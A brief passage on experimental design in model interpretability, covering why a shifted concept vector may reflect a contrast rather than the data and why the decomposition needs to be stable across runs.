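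Even a positive result might show only that *v* records a contrast, as when replacing the dogs with birds changed the "cat" vector although the cats stayed the same. To find out, one would also have to vary the text that has no emoticons. The test also needs a decomposition that gives nearly the same directions across runs on the same model. Otherwise a change in *v* could come from the method rather than the training data.
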